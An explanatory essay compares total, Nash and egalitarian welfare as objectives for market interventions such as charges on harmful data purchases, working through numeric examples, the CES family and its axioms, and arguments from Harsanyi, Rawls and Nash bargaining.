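# Total, Nash and egalitarian welfare as objectives for market interventions

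## What is a market intervention, and what is it meant to improve?

A market intervention is a rule or payment that a government, regulator or marketplace operator adds to the terms on which people trade. Examples include fuel taxes, rent caps and the fees that online marketplaces take on each sale. Most interventions help some participants and hurt others, so the designer needs a way to combine those gains and losses to judge whether an intervention makes things better overall. The usual measure is total welfare, also called utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of the participants' utilities. Two alternatives are Nash welfare, which is the product of their utilities, and egalitarian welfare, which is the utility of the worst-off participant. An intervention that is ideal by one of these measures can be poor by another.

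### Utility, harm and equilibrium

Utility is a number for how well off someone is in a given outcome, and what it measures depends on the problem. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin gives the example of a town deciding where to put a facility. A resident's utility can be minus the distance from home to the facility, and anyone can compare distances across residents. But Moulin denies that a taste for a certain piece of cake has any common scale.

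Adding up utilities requires a common scale, and in markets the obvious choice is money. Quasi-linear utility is the value of what someone gets minus what they pay. If a dataset is worth $10,000 to a firm and the firm pays $4,000 for it, the firm's utility is $6,000. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same at any level of wealth, which is more plausible for a company buying data than for a family paying rent. Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, start with this formula for buyers in a data market, then subtract from each buyer's utility the harm done by other buyers' purchases and any charge from the platform.

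That harm is an externality, an effect of one participant's purchase on another participant. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, ranks externalities among the main reasons why governments intervene in the economy. The buyer pays the seller's price but doesn't pay for the harm. In one of Hossain and Chen's examples, two competing firms buy data to improve their models, and each firm's profit depends on how good its model is relative to the other's, so when one firm's model improves, the other firm loses profit. Firms that sell different things can also harm each other. A firm that trades shares and a firm that trades currencies want different datasets, but they compete for the same employees and investors, so a dataset that makes the currency trader more profitable hurts the share trader. Data sales are especially prone to this problem because a seller can copy the data at no cost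 and sell it to everyone.

Some invented numbers show where this leads. Firms A and B can each buy a dataset for 4 (in thousands of dollars, say). It is worth 10 to each of them, and each purchase costs the rival 8 in lost business. Buying adds 6 to a firm's own utility whether or not the rival buys, so buying is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can gain by changing course alone. Here the only one has both firms buying, and each ends at 6 − 8 = −2. Had neither bought, both would be at 0. (The full name is Nash equilibrium. It honours the same John Nash as Nash welfare does, but the two ideas are separate.)

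An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The equilibrium fails this test, since both firms prefer the outcome in which neither buys. The test rarely identifies a single best outcome. "Neither buys" passes, and so does "only A buys", which leaves A at 6 and B at −8, because any change from there would make A worse off. Moulin notes more generally that Pareto optimality has nothing to do with distribution, and that an allocation that gives everything to one person will typically pass.

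Choosing among the outcomes that pass requires a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number. Moulin imagines a benevolent dictator who must rank any two lists of utilities consistently, so that if list A beats list B and B beats C, then A beats C. Adding the utilities is one such rule, and it gives 0 when neither firm buys, −2 when one does and −4 when both do. Other rules multiply the utilities or take the smallest, though zeros and ties need special handling.

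When the two firms are identical, the equilibrium is bad for both, so there is little to disagree about. If the dataset is instead worth 20 to A and everything else stays the same, A gains 16 from buying it.

| Who buys | A's utility | B's utility | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the equilibrium) | 8 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Only A | 16 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| Only B | −8 | 6 | −2 | −8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

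The total is highest when only A buys, but the worst-off firm does best when neither buys. If money can move freely, this conflict can be resolved by letting A buy alone and having A pay 12 to B, which leaves both firms at 4. If A owes the 12 no matter what either firm buys, the payment is a lump-sum transfer, meaning one that does not depend on what the payer or recipient does, so it does not change A's reasons for buying. A planner who could order any lump-sum transfer would never need to accept a smaller total for the sake of fairness, because the planner could maximize the total and then divide it. In practice, planners seldom know enough about who gains and who loses to do this, and much of the disagreement between the objectives arises for that reason.

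### What an intervention can change

Four kinds of intervention matter most for the comparison.

- A charge tied to harm makes each buyer pay some share of the damage that the purchase does to others.
- A price schedule that rises with quantity makes each further unit dearer than the one before, so that large buyers pay more per unit than small ones.
- A tax wedge opens a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, and leaves the planner with revenue to hand out.
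- A price control with rationing holds the price away from the level at which supply meets demand and lets some other rule, such as a lottery or a quota, decide who trades.

If each purchase in the table carries a charge of 8, equal to the harm it does to the rival, A still buys because the data is worth 16 to it, and B stops because the data is worth only 6 to it. This outcome has the highest total welfare, provided that the total includes whoever collects the charge. But if the platform keeps the money, B falls from −2 without intervention to −8. A charge of 17 would stop both firms from buying and bring B back to 0, but A would lose all the value it could have got from the data. Alternatively, the platform could keep the charge at 8 and pass A's payment on to B, which would leave A at 8 and B at 0. The choice of objective therefore affects both the size of the charge and who receives the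 money.

### Two meanings of "transaction cost"

Hossain and Chen call their charge a transaction cost, but most economists use the phrase for something different, the friction involved in any trade. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) describes how people have to find out prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, carry out inspections and settle disputes. He built a theory on these costs in 1937 without using the phrase. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) recalls that he called them "marketing costs" in the 1937 article and "the costs of market transactions" in a later one. He also approves of Carl Dahlman's summary, which sorts them into the costs of search and information, of bargaining and decision, and of policing and enforcement.

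"Transaction cost" can mean two things. In Coase's sense, it is the resources used up in making a deal, such as a week of lawyers' time spent on a data licence, and nobody chooses its size. It can also mean a fee that someone sets and someone receives, such as $500 that a platform adds to the licence. The fee is the only one of the two for which it makes sense to ask what objective it should serve, and "transaction charge" is a clearer name for it.

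The best-known charge of this kind is probably the currency tax proposed in *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), a reprint of a 1978 address. James Tobin wanted a uniform tax on every conversion of one currency into another, to "throw some sand in the wheels" of markets that moved money across borders faster than national economies could adjust. At a rate of 1%, someone who moves money abroad and back pays about 2% in all. That cancels an interest advantage of 8 percentage points a year if the money stays abroad for three months, but only 2 points if it stays for a full year, so the tax falls harder on quick round trips than on longer investments.

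The two senses were mixed from early on. *The History of the Concept of Transaction Costs* (Klaes, 2000) traces the term to a 1950 article by Jacob Marschak, and before that to John Hicks, who asked in 1935 why people hold cash when they could earn interest. Part of his answer was the cost of investing, in which he included stamp duties, which are a tax, along with brokerage charges and bother. Thirty years later, Kenneth Arrow described transaction costs as the gap between the price the household pays and the price the producer receives, which describes a sales tax equally well.

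Most economists, following Arthur Pigou, held that the remedy for harmful side effects was a tax on whoever caused them. Coase replied that if bargaining cost nothing, the tax would be unnecessary, because the parties would negotiate their way to the arrangement that maximises wealth, whoever held the legal rights at the start. The identical firms of the first example would sign a pact not to buy. Coase did not rule out taxes where bargaining is expensive, but he argued that one has to look at what real governments do. With hundreds of buyers on a platform, each slightly harming the rest, private bargains seem unlikely to work, so the case for a charge depends on frictions in Coase's sense, the costs of bargaining, being large.

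Coase judges success by total wealth. In the table, costless bargaining ends with only A buying, whoever has the rights. But A has to pay B at least 8 for permission if B may forbid the purchase, and nothing otherwise. The two cases are equally good by the standard of total wealth, but B is better off with the right to forbid the purchase.

### Where the question comes from

Hossain and Chen model marketplaces such as AWS Data Exchange and Snowflake, where sellers post fixed prices and buyers choose what to buy. They prove that without intervention, total welfare at equilibrium can fall about as far short of the best possible total as their model allows. Under the charge they propose, each buyer pays a share of the estimated harm it causes and receives the same share of the estimated harm it suffers. If the estimates are good, the sum of the buyers' utilities approaches its maximum as the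 share approaches one. This sum excludes the sellers' income.

In their closing discussion, they list "optimizing for non-utilitarian notions of welfare, like egalitarianism or Nash welfare" as an open problem and cite Moulin's textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare* (2004). They don't say whether the same charge would work for these objectives, or whether it would have to be larger or take a different form. They are not unusual in starting from total welfare. *Too Much Data*, another model of data markets with externalities, also uses utilitarian welfare to determine when shutting down such a market entirely would be an improvement.

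The payments in Hossain and Chen's scheme cancel out in the total, since whatever one buyer pays another receives. Hossain and Chen reasonably count this in the scheme's favour, but it also means that the total doesn't reflect who pays whom. Egalitarian and Nash welfare can change with the payments. Suppose again that only A buys. If no money changes hands, A's utility is 16 and B's is −8. If A pays B 8 to compensate for the harm, their utilities are 8 and 0, and if A pays 12, they are 4 and 4. The total is 8 in every case, but egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off firm, rises from −8 to 0 to 4. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is 0 in the second case and 16 in the third. In the first case the product is negative, and Nash welfare needs a different zero point to handle that.

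The objectives can also disagree where no money is involved. In Moulin's example, five office workers must share one of six music programs, each of which pleases only some of them. Worker 1 gets a utility of 10 from music she likes and 0 from music she dislikes. The corresponding utilities are 6 and 1 for workers 2 and 3, 5 and 1 for worker 4, and 3 and 0 for worker 5. No available program pleases both worker 1 and worker 5. The sum is highest, at 18, for a program that suits worker 1 and either worker 2 or worker 3. (Moulin prints 16, which is the total for the two satisfied workers alone, but the choice is the same.) The egalitarian rule picks the program for workers 2, 3 and 5, with a total of 16. Both programs leave someone at 0, so the rule compares the next-lowest utilities in turn until they differ, which happens at the third-lowest worker, who gets 3 instead of 1. All six programs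 are Pareto optimal, so the workers would never agree unanimously to drop any of them. Maximizing the sum leaves worker 5 with music she dislikes because worker 1's preference is stronger. Switching to the egalitarian choice lowers worker 1's utility by 10 and raises worker 5's by 3.

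## What do total, Nash and egalitarian welfare measure?

If n participants have utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, total welfare is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, Nash welfare is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, and egalitarian welfare is the smallest of these utilities. As long as the group stays the same, ranking outcomes by total utility gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. Ranking them by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ, which economists often use because sums are easier to handle than products.

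In the following invented example, total, Nash and egalitarian welfare each favor a different bundle. A large firm A and a small firm B buy data on the same platform. Each firm's utility is measured after paying the seller, in millions of dollars, say, and is zero if neither firm buys anything. A can buy a wide bundle, which adds 1.00 to its utility and costs B 0.30 in lost business. A medium bundle adds 0.65 and costs B 0.10, and a small one adds 0.40 and does not harm B. Whatever A does, B buys a dataset that adds 0.40 to B's utility and does not harm A.

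| A's bundle | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.00 | 0.10 | **1.10** | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 | **0.195** | 0.30 |
| Small | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.160 | **0.40** |

Without intervention, A buys the wide bundle. A regulator has reason to intervene if it wants to maximize Nash or egalitarian welfare, but not if it wants to maximize total welfare.

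Moving from wide to medium lowers A's utility by 0.35 and raises B's by only 0.20, so the total falls. But the product nearly doubles, because B's utility triples while A's falls by 35%. Moving from medium to small raises B's utility by a third and lowers A's by 38%, so the product falls. The minimum rises in both moves because B is worse off than A until their utilities are equal.

### Ties and the leximin ordering

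Suppose a third firm, C, has a utility of 0.05 whichever bundle A buys. The minimum is then 0.05 in all three rows, so it doesn't favor any of them. The usual fix is the leximin ordering, which breaks ties in the lowest utility by comparing the second-lowest, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. This rule also settled the egalitarian choice of music program in Moulin's office. With C in the group, the second-lowest utilities are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, so the small bundle is best again.

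A tiny change in one utility can reverse leximin's ranking of two outcomes. For example, leximin ranks an outcome with utilities 0.41 and 0.42 above one with utilities 0.40 and 10, and would still do so if the 0.41 fell to any value above 0.40. At exactly 0.40, the lowest utilities tie, so the ranking depends on the higher ones and reverses. Moulin notes that no formula that assigns each outcome a single number can reproduce the leximin ordering.

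### One family and six axioms

All three objectives belong to a single family. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, write it as

(u₁^ρ + u₂^ρ + … + uₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and call it CES welfare, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The number ρ is the inequality-aversion parameter. It can be anything up to 1 except 0, and the lower it is, the more the planner cares about equality.

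At ρ = 1 the formula is the sum of utilities. It is undefined at ρ = 0, but Moulin shows that its ranking approaches that of the product as ρ approaches 0. For ρ close to 0, u^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ log u, so the sum of the powers is approximately n plus ρ times the sum of the logarithms. When ρ is large and negative, the smallest utility dominates the sum of the powers. At ρ = −10, B's 0.30 in the medium row contributes about 169,000 and A's 0.65 contributes about 74. The outer exponent 1/ρ then turns a large sum into a low level of welfare. In the limit as ρ goes to −∞, the ranking is leximin.

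In the two-buyer example, the wide bundle is best when ρ is above about 0.62, the medium bundle when ρ is between about −1.4 and 0.62, and the small bundle when ρ is below about −1.4. So a planner can choose the small bundle without caring only about the worst-off buyer, and can choose the medium bundle without using exactly the product as the objective.

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the family to measure inequality, according to *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (Goel and Plaut, 2020). The formula doesn't determine what ρ should be. The paper cites a survey of 449 Swedish politicians that found widespread rejection of purely utilitarian decisions in healthcare. Under some conditions, the politicians would accept up to 15 of 100 preventable deaths in exchange for equality between groups. That suggests a ρ below 1 for healthcare, but I don't expect attitudes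 to preventable deaths to apply to the profits of firms that buy data.

Six axioms single the family out. Goel and colleagues list them as follows.

- Monotonicity: if one participant's utility rises and nobody else's changes, welfare rises.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which participant has which utility.
- Continuity: a tiny change in utilities never makes welfare jump.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes as it was.
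- Independence of unconcerned agents: a participant who has the same utility in two outcomes has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: shifting utility from a better-off participant to a worse-off one, so that the gap narrows and the total stays the same, does not lower welfare.

Moulin shows that when all utilities are positive, continuity, symmetry and independence of unconcerned agents together require welfare to be a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), with the same increasing function g for everyone. Independence of common scale then rules out every g except powers and the logarithm. The remaining powers include those above 1, such as u², under which welfare is 1 if one firm gets 1 and the other gets 0, but only 0.5 if each gets 0.5. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules these out. Total welfare satisfies only the weak form of the principle, which says that a transfer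 from a better-off firm to a worse-off one that narrows the gap must not lower welfare. Such a transfer leaves the total unchanged, so a planner who wanted every such transfer to count as an improvement would have to reject total welfare.

The minimum violates two of the axioms. If A rises from 0.40 to 0.90 while B stays at 0.40, the minimum doesn't change, which violates monotonicity. Including C turned a clear ranking of the three bundles into a tie, which violates the axiom that agents with nothing at stake shouldn't affect the ranking. Leximin satisfies both axioms but not continuity. Egalitarian welfare is therefore only a limiting case of the family.

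Independence of unconcerned agents is probably the easiest of the six axioms to dispute. Suppose a regulator scores each outcome by half its average utility plus half its minimum. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) allows such mixtures when the planner can compare utilities fully. With two firms, the small bundle scores highest. Adding firm C, whose utility is 0.05 in every outcome, makes the minimum the same everywhere, so the average decides and the wide bundle wins. Moulin defends the axiom on the grounds that without it, a planner has to settle exactly who belongs to the group before judging any outcome. That is a serious practical problem for a platform whose users keep changing, though someone who cares about relative standing might accept it.

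Measures of pure inequality are a worse alternative because they violate monotonicity. Hall and colleagues point out that the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, ranks costs of 3 and 3 above costs of 1 and 2, even though both people pay more.

### What each objective has to compare

In the table of bundles, B's loss of 0.30 counts as smaller than A's gain of 0.35. Changing the numbers for one or both firms shows which objectives depend on such comparisons.

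| Change to the utilities | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide | Medium | Small |
| Double B's | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Add 1 to A's | Wide | Small | Small |
| Add 1 to B's | Wide | Wide | Wide |
| Replace every u by √u | Medium | Medium | Small |
| Replace every u by e^u | Wide | Wide | Small |

Doubling B's utilities could correct a measurement error or express a judgement that a dollar matters twice as much to a small firm. Either way, the best bundle changes under the sum and the minimum but not under the product, which doubles in every row.

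We might add 1 to A's utilities to count profits that A earns elsewhere. This raises the sum by 1 in every row, so the ranking by sum stays the same, but the ranking by product changes. The ranking by minimum stays the same only because A was never worse off than B. If we add the 1 to B's utilities instead, A becomes the worse-off firm in every row, so the minimum is highest with the wide bundle.

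The last two changes apply the same formula to both firms, so they preserve which firm is worse off but not the size of the gap. Only the minimum is unaffected by all changes of this kind. Moulin reports that the sum is the only collective utility function independent of individual zero points, and that the product is the only one independent of individual scales. Moulin also reports that leximin is the only ordering that no common rescaling changes and that respects the Pigou–Dalton principle.

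What the planner knows also limits the choice of objective. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects the theorems that show which objectives remain. They assume that an outcome ranks higher if it is better for everyone, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two.

- If the planner can compare gains and losses across people, but not levels, the objective has to be a sum, possibly with different weights for different people.
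- If the planner can tell who is worse off, but not by how much, the objective is the minimum. This takes an extra fairness condition, since Hall and colleagues note that maximising the utility of the median participant would otherwise qualify too.
- If the planner can't compare people at all, the only rules left are those that follow one participant's preferences and ignore everyone else's. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) attributes the impossibility result to Amartya Sen and others. The way out is to let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark outcome as well, and the objective is then the product of everyone's gains over that benchmark.

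Dividing each firm's utility by its range across the available options puts everyone on a common scale, but the ranking can then depend on options nobody would choose. In the two-buyer example, the adjusted sum is highest for the medium bundle. Suppose the seller adds a fourth bundle, worth 0.70 to A and costing B 0.90. A would never buy it, since the wide bundle is worth more. But it triples B's range, which shrinks B's adjusted utilities, and the wide bundle now has the highest adjusted sum. Hall and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter the list of options can manipulate a rule like this.

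The product avoids the problem when the benchmark is clear. Shilov and colleagues apply it to farmers who share a limited supply of water. Farmer i has water rights cᵢ and gets qᵢ of value per unit of water, but the authority doesn't know qᵢ. If the benchmark is receiving no water, and each farmer's gain is raised to the power cᵢ to reflect the rights, the logarithm of the product is the sum of cᵢ log qᵢ + cᵢ log xᵢ, where xᵢ is the farmer's share of the water. The allocation doesn't affect the first term, so the authority can maximize the product without knowing qᵢ, by making the shares proportional to the rights. It would need to know the qᵢ to maximize the sum or the minimum. For example, if two farmers have equal rights and one gets twice as much value from each unit, the sum is highest when that farmer has all the water, and the minimum is highest when that farmer has a third of it.

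Percentages need more care than rankings. Adding 1 to A's utilities raises the medium bundle from 86% to 93% of the highest total, though the choice is the same as before. For the sum, Shilov and colleagues prove that the ratio between differences stays fixed. Going from small to wide raises the total by twice as much as going from small to medium, with or without the extra 1. For the product, the ratio between scores also stays fixed once the benchmark is set. Medium scores 1.95 times as much as wide, both before and after doubling B's utilities.

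This affects a standard measure of market failure, the price of anarchy, which compares the best achievable welfare with welfare at the worst equilibrium. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drivers who all cross the same stretch of road before choosing between two routes. Making the shared stretch slower doesn't change anyone's choice of route, but it makes the equilibrium look closer to the optimum. In a game in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility also changes the price of anarchy for total welfare, but not for Nash welfare.

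### Why the product needs a baseline

The product of utilities can rank outcomes wrongly when utilities are negative. In the earlier example of two identical rivals, each firm's utility is −2 if both buy and 0 if neither does. The product is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it ranks both buying above neither buying, although both firms prefer the reverse. Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

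The remedy is to choose a baseline utility dᵢ for each participant, multiply the gains uᵢ − dᵢ, and consider only outcomes in which everyone gains. Hall and colleagues suggest using a worst case as the baseline, such as no service or a system failure. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) discusses priority lanes on a motorway, where the baseline could be the same road without them.

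The choice of zero point can decide the result. Moulin considers a town where everyone wants a facility close to home. Two natural zero points are the same fixed distance from home for everyone, and the far end of town, which is further away for some residents than for others. These can lead to quite different locations for the facility.

In the two-buyer example, the baseline so far has been the outcome in which neither firm buys. If the regulator instead uses the market outcome without intervention, where A has 1.00 and B has 0.10, both of the other bundles make A worse off, so neither qualifies. Payments between the firms can't help, because the wide bundle already has the highest total and there is no surplus to share. A regulator who maximises the product therefore leaves the market alone. The baseline could also be what each firm would have if A bought nothing, which is 0 for A and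 0.40 for B. No bundle makes B better off than that unless A pays B. The baseline therefore determines who has to compensate whom, much as legal rights do in Coase's argument.

Most other members of the CES family need positive numbers too. Shilov and colleagues, in their work on road tolls, measure each driver's saving relative to the cost at which that driver would stay at home. If the savings are in a common unit such as money, the whole family becomes available. (They run the scale the other way, so that 0 stands for the sum, 1 for the product and infinity for the minimum.)

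Goel and colleagues describe Nash welfare as something of a compromise between the other two objectives. Elokda and colleagues object that trading fairness off against efficiency assumes that people's utilities can be compared, a comparison that Nash welfare, as a product of utilities, avoids. Their objection is convincing for private feelings of urgency, which have no common unit. For firms that measure everything in money, "compromise" seems a fair description, but it depends on the baseline. After adding 1 to A's utilities, the product and the minimum are both higher for the small bundle.

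### Welfare weights

A participant's welfare weight is the rate at which the objective rises as that participant's utility rises. For the sum, everyone's weight is 1. For the product in logarithmic form, the weight is 1/u, the slope of log u, so someone with half the utility has twice the weight. The minimum puts all the weight on the worst-off participant, but if two participants tie for last place, raising only one's utility doesn't change the minimum. For the family as a whole, the sum of the powers divided by ρ gives the same ranking as the full formula, and its slope is u^(ρ−1), which equals 1 at ρ = 1 and approaches 1/u as ρ approaches 0.

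A decision depends only on the ratio between the weights. With the medium bundle, where A has 0.65 and B has 0.30, a small gain to B counts as much as an equal gain to A under the sum, 2.2 times as much under the product, 4.7 times as much at ρ = −1 and about 4,900 times as much at ρ = −10.

These ratios explain the choices in the first table. Going from wide to medium, A loses 1.75 for every 1.00 that B gains. The sum falls because it weights the two equally. The product rises because it gives B 10 times A's weight at the start of the move and still 2.2 times at the end. Going from medium to small, A loses 2.50 for every 1.00 that B gains, and B's relative weight is now at most 2.2, so the product falls. The minimum rises with B's gains however much A loses, as long as B is worse off.

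Doubling B's utilities halves B's weight under the product, so the two changes cancel. Adding 1 to A's utilities lowers A's weight but leaves B's utilities and weight unchanged. At the medium bundle, B's weight relative to A's therefore rises from 2.2 to 5.5, which makes the move to the small bundle worthwhile.

The welfare weights determine how a planner should divide goods among buyers. Goel and Plaut show that at the optimum, the welfare weight times the value of a little more of a good is the same for every buyer who gets some of it. If B has twice A's weight, B should receive more until the last unit is worth only half as much to B as to A. They calculate these weights from the value of what buyers receive, before subtracting what they pay, partly because a planner may care about equal access to something scarce, such as water, and not only about how well off people are after paying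 for it.

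## Why would anyone maximise the product or the minimum?

Welfare weights describe how strongly each objective favors the worse-off, but a planner still needs a reason to choose one. The classic argument for the sum comes from the theory of choice under risk, for the minimum from political philosophy, and for the product from bargaining theory. Since 2016, computer scientists have added another argument for the product, which concerns indivisible goods.

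### Risk and the sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. He also assumed that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of some measure of welfare, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Harsanyi proved that the planner's measure must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus perhaps a constant.

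The assumption about indifference means that only people's expected utilities matter to the planner. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the midpoint of their two utilities and gives the planner the midpoint of the two levels of welfare. So if one list of utilities is halfway between two others, its welfare must be halfway between theirs, and only weighted sums have this property.

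A planner who maximizes the expected product or the expected minimum of firms' utilities can overrule a preference that every firm shares. Suppose firms A and B can either have a utility of 4.9 each for certain or toss a coin that gives the winner 9 and the loser 1. Both prefer the toss because it gives each an expected utility of 5. But the product is 24.01 in the certain outcome and 9 however the coin lands, and the minimum is 4.9 in the certain outcome and 1 after the toss, so the planner would choose the certain outcome under either objective.

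Such a planner could instead multiply the expected utilities, which gives the toss a score of 25. The toss then scores higher than either of its results, so the planner is no longer maximizing expected welfare and would want to toss again after seeing who won. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that preferring the toss to either result can be reasonable, because it gives both sides a fair chance at something they can't share. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject Harsanyi's assumption about how the planner treats risk.

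Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. A person's choices between lotteries don't fix the unit of that person's utility, so doubling B's utilities and halving B's weight describes the same planner. Equal weights require comparing utilities between people. This is easiest for risk-neutral firms, whose expected utility is their expected profit. The argument is weaker for households, whose choices between lotteries may reveal how cautious they are rather than how well off they are.

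### Rawls and the worst-off

In 1953 Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment that also leads to the sum. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would want the highest possible average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it or the probability of having any particular place. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

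Economists often call the minimum utility "Rawlsian welfare", but it differs from Rawls's difference principle in several ways. Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, not utility. Someone who is miserable without expensive wine has a low utility, but Rawls would not give them a larger share for that reason. He used "the least advantaged" to mean a social group, judged by its members' prospects over a whole life, not whichever individual does worst in one outcome. He put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle. He meant the principle for the basic institutions of society, and said explicitly that it was not for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

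Harsanyi replied to Rawls in 1975 that always guarding against the worst case is irrational. His example was someone in New York who turns down an excellent job in Chicago for a bad one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls answered that people should guard against the worst case only when they can't estimate the probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and the alternatives could turn out intolerably. Rationing water in a drought might come close to meeting those conditions. A data market probably doesn't, because a firm with low profits can close or change its business, and its owners may be rich.

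The minimum also has a defense that does not depend on Rawls. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed a condition now called Hammond equity. Suppose two outcomes differ only for two people, and the same person is worse off in both. If the two people disagree about which outcome is better, the planner should side with the worse-off person. Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies this condition together with symmetry, monotonicity and the requirement that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on the utilities in them.

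Hammond equity is much stronger than the Pigou–Dalton principle because it allows the total to fall and puts no limit on what the better-off person may lose. Suppose 1,000 firms have a utility of 100 each and one firm, B, has a utility of 1. Under Hammond equity, lowering one of the others to 1.02 to raise B by 0.00001 is an improvement. After 1,000 such steps, B has 1.01 and every other firm has 1.02, so the others have lost almost 99,000 in total for B's gain of 0.01. A planner who finds this unacceptable can still favor the worse-off by choosing a low but finite ρ, which limits how much others may lose for a given gain to B.

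### Bargaining and the product

John Nash's 1950 article *The Bargaining Problem* is about two people who have to agree on an outcome or a lottery between outcomes. If they fail, each gets a known disagreement utility. Nash looked for a rule that picks one agreement from any such problem and satisfies Pareto optimality and the following three axioms.

- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain the same amount.
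- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of one person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still possible, it is still chosen.

The only rule that satisfies all four maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. To see why, rescale the utilities so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product gives (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have gains totalling more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Enlarge the problem so that every pair of non-negative gains with a sum of at most 2 is feasible. This larger problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality its solution is (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also available in the original problem,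 it is the solution there too, by the last axiom.

The last axiom is the most disputed. Suppose two people can split 10 units of utility in any way and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. It still does if a new rule prevents B from getting more than 5, although B then gets the maximum possible for B and A gets only half of the maximum possible for A. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should instead get the same fraction of its best possible gain, which here gives A about 6.67 and B about 3.33.

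*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that weakening this axiom is convincing when the result should reflect the players' bargaining power. But when the welfare function comes from outside the bargain, it argues, criticism of the axiom is no longer convincing, and scale invariance becomes the axiom to question. That seems right for a regulator, because anyone who maximises a fixed objective, whether the sum, the product or the minimum, will keep the same choice when other options are removed, apart from ties.

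Scale invariance is harder to defend as a principle of fairness. Suppose two people divide $100. One is rich and values money in proportion to its amount, while the other is poor and cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the money. The product of their utilities is highest when the poor person gets $33.33 and the rich person gets $66.67. The poor person gets less because half of the money already gives them 71% of the utility they would get from all of it. This split is a plausible prediction of how they would bargain, but few people would call it fair.

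The disagreement point raises a similar problem. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that workers who would otherwise starve may agree to terrible wages, and that their agreement doesn't make the outcome good. Elokda and colleagues take a more favorable view of bargaining. They cite Ariel Rubinstein and Ken Binmore, who found that Nash's solution emerges when people make repeated offers to each other. They also suggest that New York, which argued about road pricing for almost 73 years before introducing it in 2025, might have finished sooner by aiming for Nash welfare. That is a guess, though bargaining is a reasonable model for a charge that needs the consent of the people who will pay it.

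Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura separated the product from bargaining in a 1979 article, *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", a state that is at least as bad for everyone as every outcome under consideration. From versions of Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, symmetry and continuity, they derived a ranking of all outcomes rather than a single choice. The ranking orders outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of people's gains over the origin. This avoids Sen's objection because a person's gains are no longer measured from a weak position in the market.

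The planner still has to say how bad the origin is. In the earlier example, a dataset is worth 20 to firm A and 10 to firm B, and there are no payments between the firms. Their utilities are 8 and −2 if both buy, 16 and −8 if only A buys, and 0 and 0 if neither does. If each firm loses 8 at the origin, the products are 16 × 6 = 96 when both buy, 0 when only A buys and 64 when neither does, so the market outcome, in which both buy, is best. If each firm loses 60 at the origin, the products are 3,944 when both buy, 3,952 when only A buys and 3,600 when neither does, so it is best for only A to buy, as it is under the sum. The product gives nearly the same ranking as the sum when the origin is far below every outcome, because everyone's gains over it are then nearly equal in proportion.

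### Dividing goods that nobody can split

The newer case for maximising the product applies to goods that only one participant can have, such as an exclusive licence, an advertising slot or a fishing permit. Ordinary data sales are different, because the seller can give everyone a copy. For exclusive goods, getting nothing is the natural baseline, so the case doesn't require a disagreement point or an origin with debatable numbers. Most of the results also assume additive utilities, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' separate values.

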